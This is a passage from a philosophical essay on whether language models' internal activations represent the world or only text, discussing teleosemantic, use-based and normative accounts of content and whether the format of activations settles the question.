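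Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, raises a related objection. Teleosemantic theories became credible by explaining animals that had to eat and escape danger, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language. The models' selection history therefore derives its connection to the world from the humans who judge that language.

Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a connection to the world through other people is still a connection. They distinguish *how* a state comes to have content, which may depend on other people, from *whether* it has content of its own. People also learn most of what they know about distant places from others, and we don't conclude that their thoughts are only about their teachers' beliefs. This is a good reply to the objection that the connection is indirect, but it doesn't show that the connection reaches the facts and not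 just people's beliefs about them.

I think the answer depends on what kind of mistakes the judges make. Suppose they compare a true and a false answer to each of 1,000 questions and choose the true one 950 times. If the other 50 choices are random slips, the truth is the only pattern in the judges' choices that a model can learn, so it makes sense to say that training selects for the truth. If the 50 are popular misconceptions, a model can learn those too. A model that always gave the true answers would win 950 comparisons, but one that gave the answers people believe would win all 1,000. On these questions the ICML paper has the better argument.

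Training can also reward success that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robots that learn from images, language and actions together, where success depends on what happens in the world. Such systems are no longer text-bound. But a text-bound model can learn to write computer programs from a reward for passing tests, and whether a program passes doesn't depend on what people believe.

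The ICML paper also argues that a system can deal competently with the world without having states that are about the world, at least where understanding is concerned. Someone who knew only what geographers believe about Poland would answer questions about Poland correctly nearly every time, and would go wrong only where the geographers were wrong.

### History or present use

If content depends on training history, probes and interventions can't establish it by themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match a trained model's exactly. They accept that the untrained model's states would represent nothing, at least at first. But every probe and intervention would give the same results for both models.

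*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) avoids this consequence by tying content to what people design, deploy or use a system to do. The function of a part of the system is then whatever it does to help with that task, even if nobody knows about it. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know this, but forming those structures was still the minerals' function, because that is how they helped the concrete do what the Romans used it for.

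On this account, if people use a chatbot to learn facts, the answer "Warsaw" becomes wrong as soon as Poland's capital moves, whatever the judges believed during training. This fits the usual aim of interpretability researchers, who want to explain why a model fails at the tasks people now give it. The drawback is that a state's content can change without the network changing. If a linguist used the same model to study how people write about Poland, the same activations could have the function of tracking text.

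Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, raises a problem for the view that users' intentions decide what something represents. Someone who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, which still represents Lisbon. If use alone determined what the map represents, misuse would be impossible. Ruyant instead appeals to norms of appropriate use, and concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have constructed, not the world directly. This conclusion is about the whole model as a tool, like a map, so it leaves open what the model's activations represent for the rest of the network.

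### Can a state be wrong by itself?

So far, both sides have assumed that a network's history or use could make its states right or wrong. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues instead that correctness depends on human practices of giving and assessing reasons. Someone who tells a friend that Warsaw is the capital of Poland makes a commitment that the friend can challenge, and the speaker may then have to defend it, withdraw it or lose some credibility. A chatbot can produce the same sentence, but only the people who read it assess it and bear responsibility for it.

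Fenoglio argues that better performance isn't enough for a system to make commitments, because making a commitment requires a position in a practice where participants assess one another, not an ability that tests could detect. No fact about a system in isolation determines whether it has that position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

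Fenoglio is mainly concerned with what models write, but the reasoning also threatens claims about activations:

1. A state has content only if it can be right or wrong.
2. Being right or wrong requires a norm.
3. Norms exist only where participants in a practice hold one another to account.
4. An activation takes no part in any such practice.

Activations would then have no content apart from what people read into them. The probes and interventions would show causes and effects, but never that an activation misrepresented something.

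A defender of representation can reject the third step. A rat that plans a route into a wall because its place cells are wrongly linked has made a mistake, whether or not anyone assesses its reasons. A network's training or use could likewise set a standard for what counts as a mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish the text a model produces from its activations, and argue that the activations refer to things in the world and have truth conditions. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything or perform linguistic acts. A chatbot could therefore represent Warsaw as the capital without asserting that it is.

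Some critics would deny that even the rat represents the wall's absence. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, discuss an objection to teleosemantics by Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hold that basic minds "target, but do not contentfully represent" particular things. On this view, the rat can navigate wrongly without representing anything falsely. The view is consistent, but allowing for such errors makes the objection much less damaging to interpretability research. If an activation can miss its target, researchers can use that to explain a network's failures, whether or not they call it misrepresentation. They would still have to say whether the target is the world or text.

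A more awkward problem is that the representationalist answer seems to require very little. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post asked how their account distinguishes a language model from a simple industrial controller, whose internal states engineers also select because they guide successful behaviour. One can accept that the controller's states have content, since content alone doesn't make a world model. But then the account can't by itself explain what is special about a network that represents a board or a map.

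### Whether format avoids the problem

Judging world models by format doesn't avoid these disputes. Researchers can describe how a network's activations are arranged without saying what the arrangement represents, and the arrangement doesn't depend on the network's history or on anyone's practices. For example, they might find that the activations for 1,000 city names lie close to a curved surface. But to call the arrangement a map of cities, they have to say that the points stand for cities and not for their names.

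If text has the same structure as the world, the structure of a network's activations can't show which of the two they represent. Suppose each activation corresponds to a city's name, and closer activations correspond to names that are more strongly associated in text. If more strongly associated names belong to cities that are closer together, then closer activations correspond to closer cities. The same arrangement is therefore a map of both the names' associations and the land. Landau and Keren make the same point about studies that find similar arrangements in different AI models. These studies show that the models organise information similarly, but not what the information is about.

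The choice of content also affects how to judge the format. It makes sense to look for a grid if Othello-GPT's activations represent a board, but a grid is irrelevant if they represent a class of move lists, for which a tree of possible continuations might be a better format. A requirement that the format's constraints match the domain's can be applied only once the domain is specified.

Format can still provide evidence about content where text and the world have different structures. People write about London and New York together far more often than about London and most small towns in Kent, though the Kent towns are much closer. If the distances between a model's activations matched the distances in kilometres in such cases, the match would be harder to dismiss as a side effect of word associations. However, this evidence wouldn't settle whether the model's representation of Poland's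 capital is about the world or about text. If the government moved to Kraków, the distances between cities and the model's activations would stay the same, and so, for a while, would what people write.
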